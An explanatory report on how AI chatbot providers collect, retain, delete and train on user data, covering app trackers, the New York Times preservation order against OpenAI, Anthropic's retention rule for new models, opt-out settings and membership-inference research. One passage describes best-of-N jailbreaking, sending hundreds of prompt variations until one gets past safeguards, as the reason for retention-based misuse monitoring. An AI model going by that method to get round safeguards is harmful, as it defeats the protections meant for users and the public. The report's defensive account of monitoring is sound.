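These counts somewhat overstate the legal problem. European law accepts categories of recipients, so a policy that mentions "analytics services" may comply without naming any, though official guidance favours names. A crash reporter is also less intrusive than an advertising network. Of the 77 pairs of app and tracker that Georgiou and colleagues saw in use, 32 involved advertising or measuring it. They recorded which companies the apps contacted, but not what each company received.

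Still, an advertising network can learn a lot without reading a conversation. Android gives each device an advertising identifier that all its apps share. A network with components in both a therapy app and a shopping app can link the two and infer that the shopper is looking for mental-health support. An app maker's promise to keep conversations private doesn't cover this tracking. The problem is older than chatbots. Georgiou and colleagues cite earlier work in which 29 of 36 apps for depression and quitting smoking sent data to Google or Facebook.

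Chatbots add another recipient, the company that runs the model. According to their policies, 14 of the 25 apps send user data to outside AI providers, but only five name the providers. The rest use phrases such as "AI services". Three apps whose main feature is a chatbot don't mention outside AI processing, although they may run their own models.

Researchers can rarely fill this gap by recording traffic, because the phone usually sends the message to the app maker's server, and they can't see where the server sends it next. Georgiou and colleagues typed a canary phrase into the apps and could trace it in five, where it went to the app maker's own servers. They learned more in two cases. Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of each coaching message straight from the phone to an Amazon text-to-speech service that Rocky's policy does not mention. Rosebud, a journaling app, names OpenAI, Anthropic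 and Groq in its policy, but the app downloaded a list of models that also included one from Google. The list shows that Rosebud had made the Google model available, but not whether the app had used that model on anyone's journal.

Some of the omissions appear to be careless. After Georgiou and colleagues wrote to all 25 developers in November 2026, Limbic replied that it never uses the microphone permission its app declares. The permission had come with another company's customer-support component, and Limbic said it would remove it. Hapday updated its policy within days to name its analytics services and AI providers. Only three developers had replied by 19 November.

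### What open-source code can settle

Gergely argues that OpenAI could hardly hide a file upload in Codex, because the client's source code is public and someone would notice. Readers of published code can see what kinds of data a program can send, to which addresses, and whether a given setting controls this. Most of Codex's metric names are in a single file, so a reader can compare them with OpenAI's list. ferstar had to unpack ZCode's installed program to learn that two of its switches did not stop uploads. If the code had been published, any user could have checked this before installing ZCode.

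But someone has to read the code, and Willison counted 950,933 lines of it in Codex. Readers also can't tell from the code what happens on the provider's servers, including how the provider has set its server-side flags. Such flags can also protect users. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code as open source, but zhanghandong studied restored source code and describes a flag that lets Anthropic shut off telemetry remotely if an event turns out to contain sensitive data. The flag has one field for Anthropic's own channel and one for Datadog, a monitoring company that Anthropic's *Data usage* page does not mention. The Datadog field alone doesn't show that Claude Code sends Datadog anything.

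As with Grok Build, the program most users install may differ from the published source, sometimes for ordinary reasons. In a note attached to a code change, OpenAI (2025) explained that its official Codex downloads included the OpenTelemetry export, while builds compiled from the source left it out by default. The difference was harmless, because the export sends nothing until a customer sets it up. But a developer who compiled Codex at that time and found no export code would have been wrong to assume that the official download had none either.

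A tester can show that the published source matches the download by compiling the source and comparing the hashes of the two files. This works only if the company makes its builds reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file. Otherwise, small differences in tools or settings change the hash even when the code is the same. Users who can't make the comparison can still record the installed program's traffic, a test that doesn't depend on the published source being accurate. Either way, the result applies only to the version tested. Codex went from version 0.9.0 in Pye's test to 0.147.0 in the October 2026 comparison, about fourteen months later.

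## How long providers keep data, and the exceptions to deletion

Users can use an intercepting proxy to record a prompt leaving their machine, but they can't see whether the provider deletes its copy. Outsiders learn about retention mostly from the providers' own pages and occasionally from a court. Two providers began to keep data that their terms had led customers to think they would delete or never store. OpenAI did so in May 2025 because a judge ordered it to, and Anthropic did so in June 2026 to monitor its most capable models more closely.

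### Current periods

Most providers promise on their retention pages to delete data within 30 days, but the 30 days don't always start at the same point. They start when the provider receives the request for API logs, but only when the user deletes the chat for saved chats. A provider can therefore keep a saved chat for years without breaking a 30-day promise.

The table's retention periods for OpenAI come mainly from its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The periods for Anthropic come from its *How long do you store my data?*, which covers personal plans, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

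| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats on personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Chats that the user allows for training | No limit stated for copies separated from the account | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Saved chats on business plans | Until the user or administrator deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user or administrator deletes them, then up to 30 days |
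| API | Logs up to 30 days, saved conversations and files until the customer deletes them | Up to 30 days, uploaded files until the customer deletes them |
| API with ZDR | Not stored after the answer | Not stored after the answer, except with some models |

Anthropic has both shortened and lengthened these periods. An older help page, *How long do you store personal data?*, gave 90 days for ordinary prompts and ten years for feedback. Those periods are now 30 days and five years. *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) introduced the five-year period for training data and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training. The longer period applies only to new or resumed chats, so it covers an old conversation if the user reopens it with the training setting on.

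Business customers have more control, but their terms are more scattered. A company on Claude Enterprise can choose how long saved chats are kept, with a minimum of 30 days. Anthropic says this setting doesn't cover several products, including features that run Claude Code in the cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a page for developers, adds that transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines can be available through its Compliance API, an interface for organisations' record-keeping. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the company has set a shorter period. An administrator who read only the general page for organisations would not expect this.

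The two pages also describe API data retention differently. The developer page says Anthropic doesn't retain prompts and outputs by default, except those sent to certain models. The general page says Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, which implies that it stores them first. The developer page may cover only the storage that individual features need, not ordinary logs, but a customer would have to ask Anthropic to be sure.

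### What remains after a user deletes a chat

Suppose someone on a personal Claude plan has a conversation about their medication, clicks thumbs-down on one answer, and later deletes the chat. The chat disappears from their history immediately, and Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. But because of the thumbs-down, Anthropic also stored the entire conversation as feedback, which it keeps for up to five years. Its retention page doesn't say that deleting the chat removes this copy.

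If Anthropic's automated systems had also flagged the chat as violating its usage policy, the company could keep the text for up to two years and the classification score for up to seven. If the training setting was on, the chat may already be part of a training run. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat in future training, but it does not remove the chat from runs in progress or from models it has already trained.

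OpenAI has similar exceptions but gives fewer time limits. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) says it may keep content that led to a ban for breaking its rules, and gives no time limit. Deletion also does not remove a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, which it may do when the user allows training. De-identifying a chat means removing the details that link it to a person, such as names and account numbers. De-identification protects a user who asked for a recipe better than one who described a rare illness and a small town, because the remaining text may still identify the second person.

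Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't always delete its files. OpenAI may offer a checkbox for deleting them too, but if the user clears it or doesn't see one, files saved in the account's library stay there.

Both companies also make an exception for legal obligations, which can range from a subpoena about one account to an order about all accounts.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits only what the provider stores, so the provider usually still scans prompts for misuse. The protection ZDR gives depends on which features the customer uses, because some features can't work without storing data.

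A law firm with ZDR could send a contract to Claude in an ordinary request, and Anthropic would not keep it. If the firm uploaded the same contract through the Files API, Anthropic would keep it until the firm deleted it or it reached an expiry date. Anthropic keeps data from batch jobs, which process many requests together at a later time, for 29 days. It documents these exceptions and treats such requests as a choice to step outside ZDR, but its API accepts them without an error. For customers under Anthropic's arrangement for American health data, the API blocks most features that the arrangement doesn't cover. Anthropic could offer ZDR customers the same block, but some would probably not want it, since a firm may have ZDR for client files and still be content to upload a public document.

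OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) also varies by feature. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores a developer's instruction to save a response from its main interfaces, but it keeps saved conversations and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. OpenAI says prompt caching, which saves intermediate calculations so the model needn't reprocess the same long text, may leave encrypted data on its machines for up to 24 hours.

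The exceptions for harmful content differ more. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. It otherwise excludes ZDR customers' content from its misuse logs, but it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from specific customers for particular models if it tells them in writing beforehand.

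Zero data retention (ZDR) covers the content of requests, but providers may still keep other records. According to OpenAI's *Admin and audit logs API for the API Platform*, ZDR does not affect logs of administrative events, such as changes to users and API keys. Anthropic may still keep usage statistics from Claude Code under ZDR if the customer has metrics logging on.

### The order to keep deleted chats

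The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles. The Times and other news organisations wanted to search ChatGPT's output logs, the records of what the chatbot had written, for copied journalism. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting logs that might be evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside the deleted chats or anonymise them. OpenAI cited users' wishes and the many privacy laws that let people demand deletion.

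By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the data aside without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order.

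The court order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, was alarmed that it reached supposedly temporary chats and the output of paying API customers. The court exempted ChatGPT Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May, although OpenAI stored those customers' chats. ChatGPT Edu and API use under ZDR were also exempt. ZDR customers had firmer protection because OpenAI had no stored copy of their data to preserve.

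OpenAI said it put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. It called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. A ChatGPT user named Hunt tried to join the case because he feared that the news organisations would get deleted chats and publish them. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* reports that Wang rejected his request because his privacy questions were not at issue in a copyright case. That left only OpenAI to argue in that court for the millions of people with an interest in the order.

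The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving logs would understate the copying. The inference justifies concern about the evidence, but it is little guide to most deleted chats, which people may remove for various private reasons.

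According to Ars Technica, as quoted in beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, Stein also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process, as it was then doing. OpenAI had publicly promised users that it would delete chats within 30 days unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where users' deleted chats had been under the order for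 more than four months.

OpenAI says the data it still holds is from April to September 2025. The range probably starts before the May order because chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days would still have been on OpenAI's servers.

The agreement also makes an exception for accounts associated with nearly 90 internet domains that the news organisations listed. OpenAI must keep preserving these accounts' output logs, wherever the users are. Most of the domains appear to belong to news sites, including that of the Indian newspaper *Deccan Herald*. OpenAI's public update of 22 October leaves out this exception, so someone with an affected account could read it and wrongly conclude that deletion was back to normal.

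### The 20 million conversations

The news organisations also sought chats that users had not deleted. They first asked for 120 million and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample also excluded deleted and temporary chats, so it was separate from the data under the preservation order, though headlines often confused the two.

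OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the results of searches for the plaintiffs' material. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Chats without news content were still relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three privacy safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. Stein also noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

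Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports OpenAI's statement that the plaintiffs could search the data but not copy or print anything irrelevant to the case. Anderson Kill questioned how thoroughly identifying details had been removed. However, too much may have been removed. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the plaintiffs received a sample so heavily redacted that the court called it unusable.

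In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it had installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing, for two years, tools that could search its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The motion presents only their side, and OpenAI had not responded when ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) appeared the same day.

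According to one allegation, reported by Сизов, an OpenAI engineer testified that the company had built an internal collection of about 78 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations before the lawsuit, to measure copying. If that is right, the exception for de-identified copies could mean that a user who deleted every chat in their account removed nothing from that collection.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

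On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for both models, including from customers with zero data retention (ZDR) and those who reached the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Nothing changed for personal plans, which already had retention.

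Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each prompt separately and keeps no record could not detect the pattern of failed attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect unless the provider can compare the thief's traffic with the account's normal traffic.

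This is a sound argument for keeping some record of past requests, but a weaker one for this particular rule. Neither page explains why the period is 30 days rather than ten, or why the record has to be the full text. The announcement says that Anthropic saw substantial evidence of attempted misuse, but gives no figure for how many attacks the retained data helped the company catch. The argument also doesn't require Anthropic to hold the data, as the company's later change of policy showed.

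Anthropic promised not to train on the data or use it for anything except safety. It said that staff could not read the conversations by default, only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. It would delete everything after 30 days except flagged content and anything it had to keep by law. These conditions are stricter than those for most consumer chats, but customers can't tell how often Anthropic applies the exceptions to deletion. In the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter objected that the original promise of deletion in "almost all cases" let Anthropic hold data for as long as it liked, which overstates the problem because Anthropic names the exceptions.

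Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) told its business clients that the rule overrode signed zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, with no opt-out. In practice, a customer had to turn retention on. According to Anthropic's developer page, a request to Fable 5 returns an error if the organisation hasn't enabled retention. An administrator can enable it for one workspace, after accepting the terms, and keep ZDR for the rest. Older models remained available under the old terms. Customers therefore could not use the best model with ZDR, but the rule did not make Anthropic start storing requests they were already sending under ZDR.

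Many large customers chose to do without the model or limit its use. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use and that firms in finance, health care and law could not adopt it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* lists further companies, citing The Information, although some of them feared that their data would be used for training, which Anthropic had ruled out. The GDPR allows a processor to store data for a legitimate purpose under a proper contract, so Willing's claim that storing the data would breach it is too broad. Anthropic's account of the objections is more specific. A customer that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients and amend their contracts, and rules on privileged legal material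 or drug-safety reports restrict who may read such documents.

Trusted Intelligence's *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* defended the rule, arguing that Anthropic was being honest about a real trade-off and predicting that every provider of frontier models would eventually adopt a similar one. Within weeks, however, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) that it would keep offering ZDR and monitor for misuse without giving its staff access to customers' content.

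Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule began, by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, business customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated systems send any warnings to the customer's staff. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in November for every Fable and Mythos model, including version 5.2. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a temporary option for eligible customers' internal applications, and Anthropic may modify or withdraw it. Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement is therefore only partly true.

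The new systems also stretch the term "zero data retention" (ZDR). Anthropic says its design gives the same privacy as ZDR, but The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. OpenAI's version for ZDR customers likewise keeps content in storage that the customer controls. The provider retains nothing, but a copy exists for at least as long as monitoring requires it, and a court could order the customer to produce it. These designs are therefore less useful to a company that chose ZDR to avoid having any record than to one that chose it to keep its data from outsiders.

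### Notice and reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced what they were doing, and neither clearly broke the wording of its terms. But customers had made decisions based on the earlier promises, and how much the notice helped them depended on when it came.

Anthropic gave notice before any customer had sent Fable a prompt, so an administrator could read the terms, refuse them and keep using an older model. This is close to how a fair change of terms should work, though refusing becomes a greater disadvantage as the older models fall further behind. However, the notice reached only Anthropic's direct customers. Forrester warns that a software supplier can switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. The supplier's administrator would see and accept Anthropic's terms, but clients whose documents went through the software might not find out unless their contracts required the supplier to tell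 them.

OpenAI's notice could not work in the same way. Its post explaining the order to users is dated 5 June 2025, 23 days after Wang signed the order. Someone who read the post could stop using ChatGPT, but could do nothing about a chat they had typed in April, relying on the deletion promise, and deleted in early May.

OpenAI says it had no choice, and it did fight the order. Stein correctly read the agreement as allowing retention for legal process. But an ordinary person who reads "unless we are legally required" would think of a criminal investigation into a particular account, and few would imagine an order that suspended deletion for nearly everyone in a lawsuit between other parties. While the order was in force, OpenAI could have stated the exception more clearly on the deletion screen, where the people affected would have seen it.

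For users, a promise to delete data differs in practice from a promise not to store it. Court orders and new safety rules can delay deletion, as OpenAI's users found. Not storing data protected ZDR customers from the preservation order, but that protection lasts only as long as the provider offers ZDR for the model they want to use.

### Why users can't confirm a deletion

A provider can still hold a copy of data that a user no longer sees. After a company deletes a file from its ChatGPT library, a request for it through OpenAI's business interface may return "File not found in workspace", but OpenAI says backups may hold the file for up to 30 more days. The same message would appear a year later, when no copy should remain.

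Users can also look for deleted chats by exporting their history from ChatGPT's settings. If a chat that the user deleted two months ago appears in the export, OpenAI has not deleted it. If the chat is missing, it may still exist in backups, misuse logs or de-identified copies, which the export may not include. Between May and September 2025, OpenAI kept deleted chats in a separate system that it could open only for legal purposes, so an export would presumably have left them out.

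Canaries don't solve this problem. If a tester planted one in a chat and then deleted the chat, the string would turn up later only if the provider had used it somewhere visible, such as in training. The tester wouldn't detect a copy left unused in a backup, and would have no later event to wait for, whereas an upload has to cross the network at some point.

OpenAI says it keeps an audit record of each erasure request to verify that it complied. An auditor or regulator with access to its systems could compare this record with the data still in storage. Unlike most users, the news organisations accuse OpenAI of deleting logs it should have kept. Even with a judge's orders supporting them, they have spent more than two years arguing about which logs exist.

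## Whether conversations are used for training, and whether outsiders can tell

Training on a chat changes the model, which anyone with an account can query, while keeping a copy of the chat does not. Outsiders can therefore, in principle, test a provider's statements about training more directly than its statements about deletion, but in practice they still rely mostly on the statements themselves, which vary by account and change over time.

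### The current defaults

Most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default in late September 2026, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). That week, James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026) explained how to opt out at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. Three days later, the digital-rights group EFF published its own guide, *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026).

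At OpenAI, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and the API, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Personal users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings or file a "do not train on my content" request through OpenAI's privacy portal. A parent may control the setting for a teenager's linked account. API customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a web page where developers try out models.

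Codex has the same default as ChatGPT on personal plans, but it also has a separate setting for training on "full environments". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that neither the ChatGPT switch nor the portal changes this setting, but does not specify whether it is on by default. A developer who has opted out in ChatGPT therefore has to check it in Codex's own settings.

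Anthropic asks new personal users to choose during sign-up whether their conversations can be used for training. At both companies, the default depends on whether the customer is a person or an organisation, not on the price of the plan. Under Google's API terms, it depends on whether the customer pays.

### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic was the exception among the large providers because its policy was not to train on personal users' conversations by default. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described this approach as "opt-in". As late as July 2025, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* promised not to train on these conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback or otherwise given permission, or Anthropic had flagged them for a safety review.

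On 28 August Anthropic reversed the default. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code on those plans, but not to business, government, education or API customers. A pop-up asked existing users to accept the new terms and choose whether to allow training. For users who allowed it, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years.

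Anthropic moved the original deadline of 28 September to 8 October. Its revision log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists the change among "minor updates". The announcement still has its August date but now gives the October deadline, so a reader cannot tell from it that the deadline moved.

Critics focused on the pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button above a small switch for training that was already on, with a faint "Not now" beside it. A "dark pattern" is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Someone who clicked "Accept" without reading the rest agreed to training.

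According to Anthropic's announcement, users who ignored the pop-up had to make a selection after the deadline before they could keep using Claude. The Decoder therefore overstates the policy when it reports that anyone who did not opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. However, the switch was pre-set to allow training, so users could agree to it by clicking through quickly.

The Decoder also argues that the screen breaks European law because a pre-ticked box is not valid consent under the GDPR. It is right about pre-ticked boxes, but Anthropic may not be relying on consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that the update invoked a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI has a positive impact on society. If that is the legal basis, a regulator would have to weigh more than the pre-set switch.

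Anthropic said publicly that it wanted the data because real conversations would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and would help later models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It defended the longer retention by citing the length of its development cycles. According to heise's *Opt-out required*, the company said that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over a longer period would make their behaviour more stable.

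The length of development cycles explains why 30 days is too short, but not why the period should be five years, which would cover two and a half cycles even at the slower pace. The argument about quality is stronger, particularly for coding. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that a chatbot company rarely knows whether an answer helped, since few people rate answers and most just leave, whereas the transcript of a coding session contains the request, the files, the test results and the user's complaints about what still fails. The transcript is much better training material because it records whether the work succeeded. The essay adds that these transcripts capture how a person solves problems, which no filter for names and account numbers can remove.

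Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* called the change "quiet", which is unfair to Anthropic. The company published an announcement, emailed users and showed them a pop-up about six weeks before the final deadline. People who had chosen Claude because it did not train on chats could refuse and keep the old terms, but this was no longer the default. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote, "While our products have evolved, our commitments haven't", and listed commitments not to sell data, not to show advertisements, and to let users control training. The list omits its earlier commitment not to train on chats unless the user asked it to.

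### What an opt-out leaves in place

OpenAI and Anthropic make different promises about chats a user had before turning off training in ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company stops using stored chats in future training runs, though, as with deleted chats, it doesn't undo past training. OpenAI promises only that "new conversations" will not be used. Its page does not rule out training a later model on the older ones.

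| What the user sent | OpenAI, after an opt-out | Anthropic, after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| New chats | No training | No training |
| Older saved chats | No promise | No use in new training runs |
| Chats in finished models | Remain | Remain |
| Chats rated with a thumb up or down | May train on the whole chat | May train on the whole chat |
| Chats flagged by safety filters | Not covered on its training page | May train safety models on them and use them in research |

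OpenAI's version of the page did not mention the exception for ratings in March 2026 but did by August. A user who read the page in spring and opted out would have had to read it again to learn that a thumbs-down could make a whole conversation available for training. Anthropic separates rated conversations from the user's ID before using them and says it does not combine them with the user's other chats. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes any passage the user copies from a Drive document into the chat.

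Anthropic's safety exception has become broader. In July 2025 the company could use flagged chats to detect and act on violations of its usage policy, including by training classifiers, the programs that flag chats. It now also reserves the right to use them to "advance our safety research". That could cover a great deal of its work, since Anthropic describes itself as a safety and research company. Users have no setting to turn this off, and a filter can flag a harmless chat by mistake.

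According to *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, no major coding agent let consumers delete individual transcripts from the provider's servers as of January 2026. Someone who had accidentally exposed a medical record could only delete their account, or turn training off and wait out the 30 days.

Some users doubt that the switch stays off. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) draws on a September discussion on the forum Hacker News, where people reported finding ChatGPT's switch on again after an app update or a change of plan. Several users in the EU said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The reports are anecdotes, and some could come from people who changed the setting in one workspace and later looked at another. They do not show that OpenAI trained on anyone's chats. A user can reduce the risk by also filing the portal request, since OpenAI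 says either method is enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a separate mode for a single sensitive question. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even when the account allows training. OpenAI's promise not to train on Temporary Chats applies only "while they remain temporary". None of these choices changes what the client sends. Users of Grok Build discovered this when its training switch did not stop the uploads.

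### Who reads the conversations

Companies also have people read some chats, to check a filter's decision or to judge the quality of training data. Anthropic's pages differ on who can do this. Its explanation of how it complies with data-protection law says that employees cannot open conversations by default, except that users may consent as part of giving feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team may review a chat to enforce the usage policy. But *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds another group, "a small number of personnel involved in model training", who may have access to the chats of users who allow training. Software first separates those chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive details.

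Someone who read only the first page would conclude that allowing training does not expose their chats to staff. Even the second page doesn't include how many people have access or how many conversations they read. It also includes advice not to enter health records, passwords or bank details.

Google is blunter with individual users of Gemini CLI, warning them in its terms not to submit "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", as quoted in *The Coding Agent Data Deal*. Google anonymises free-tier data, but the essay notes that Google then cannot delete a transcript at the user's request because it no longer knows whose it is.

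Outsiders have no test for human reading, but they do have tests for training.

### Membership inference

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model so that the training texts become more probable. A model should therefore assign a slightly higher probability to a text it trained on than to a comparable text it did not train on. Researchers test for this difference to infer whether a text was in the training set, a method called membership inference.

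Before today's chatbots, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested whether outsiders could tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, they tried this on models that sort records into categories, built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in it would reveal that they had been a patient.

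A high probability proves little by itself, because any model assigns high probability to a cliché. The tester needs to know what probability the model would have assigned to the text if it had not trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argued that nobody outside the company can know this for a commercial model. They treat an accusation as a statistical test, which is convincing only if the accuser shows that it has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely give a positive result for a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring this rate directly would mean training the model again many times without the text. Outsiders lack the rest of the training data and the training procedure, and even with both they could not afford it.

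Researchers had tried easier ways to estimate the rate, and Zhang and colleagues object to each. Some compared the suspect text with texts published after the model's training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer texts mention newer events, so a model may treat the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to training. Others reduced this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date. That works only for a few weeks' worth of texts, and the company may have collected the source long before the official date.

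A third group proposed comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the internet is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him. Once a text is published, people write about it, and the model may have learned from what they wrote.

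This last objection is weaker for private chats. Nobody reviews or quotes a conversation that only its author and the provider have seen, so a user who kept an unsent version of a message would have a fairer comparison than a novelist does. The other difficulties are still enough to stop an ordinary user of a hosted model from running this kind of test.

### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found

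In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later measured how well a test could work if the tester had what Zhang and colleagues say outsiders lack. They trained more than 4,000 small language models on different selections of web text, so that for each text they could compare models that had trained on it with models that had not.

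The test's score is the chance that it ranks a text from the training set above one from outside it. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Under ordinary training conditions the best result was 0.699, and the largest model attacked, with about a billion parameters, gave only 0.553. Doubling the number of comparison models from 128 to 256 improved the score by only 0.2%. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, helped more, raising the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

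Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to real practice. They re-ran a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose recipe and data the Allen Institute for AI has published. Before the run, they paired 7,814 documents with others of similar subject, length and difficulty, and chose at random which of each pair to insert into the training data. The Institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the control.

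In 4,832 of the pairs, the document was new to the model and was inserted once. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of these pairs, but the average gain was only about 2% per token. When Banaei and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the unseen documents, it detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, and a refined version detected 8.8%. With a threshold set only for the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test detected 52% of the inserted short posts from that site.

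Those figures assume an almost perfect comparison model. Someone testing ChatGPT has no comparison model, and without one, no method caught more than 1.6%.

Even the 3.8% is less useful than it looks, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the candidate documents were in the training data. If half were, about 79% of the flags would be right. If only one in 500 was, more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms. A user who has opted out and suspects the provider of training anyway is presumably in the second situation, since they are looking for a rare breach.

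Groups of documents gave much better evidence than single documents. The test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needed 87 pairs with a weaker comparison model, the published version from just before the final stage. Banaei and colleagues conclude that a claim about a collection can be sound even when a claim about one document is not.

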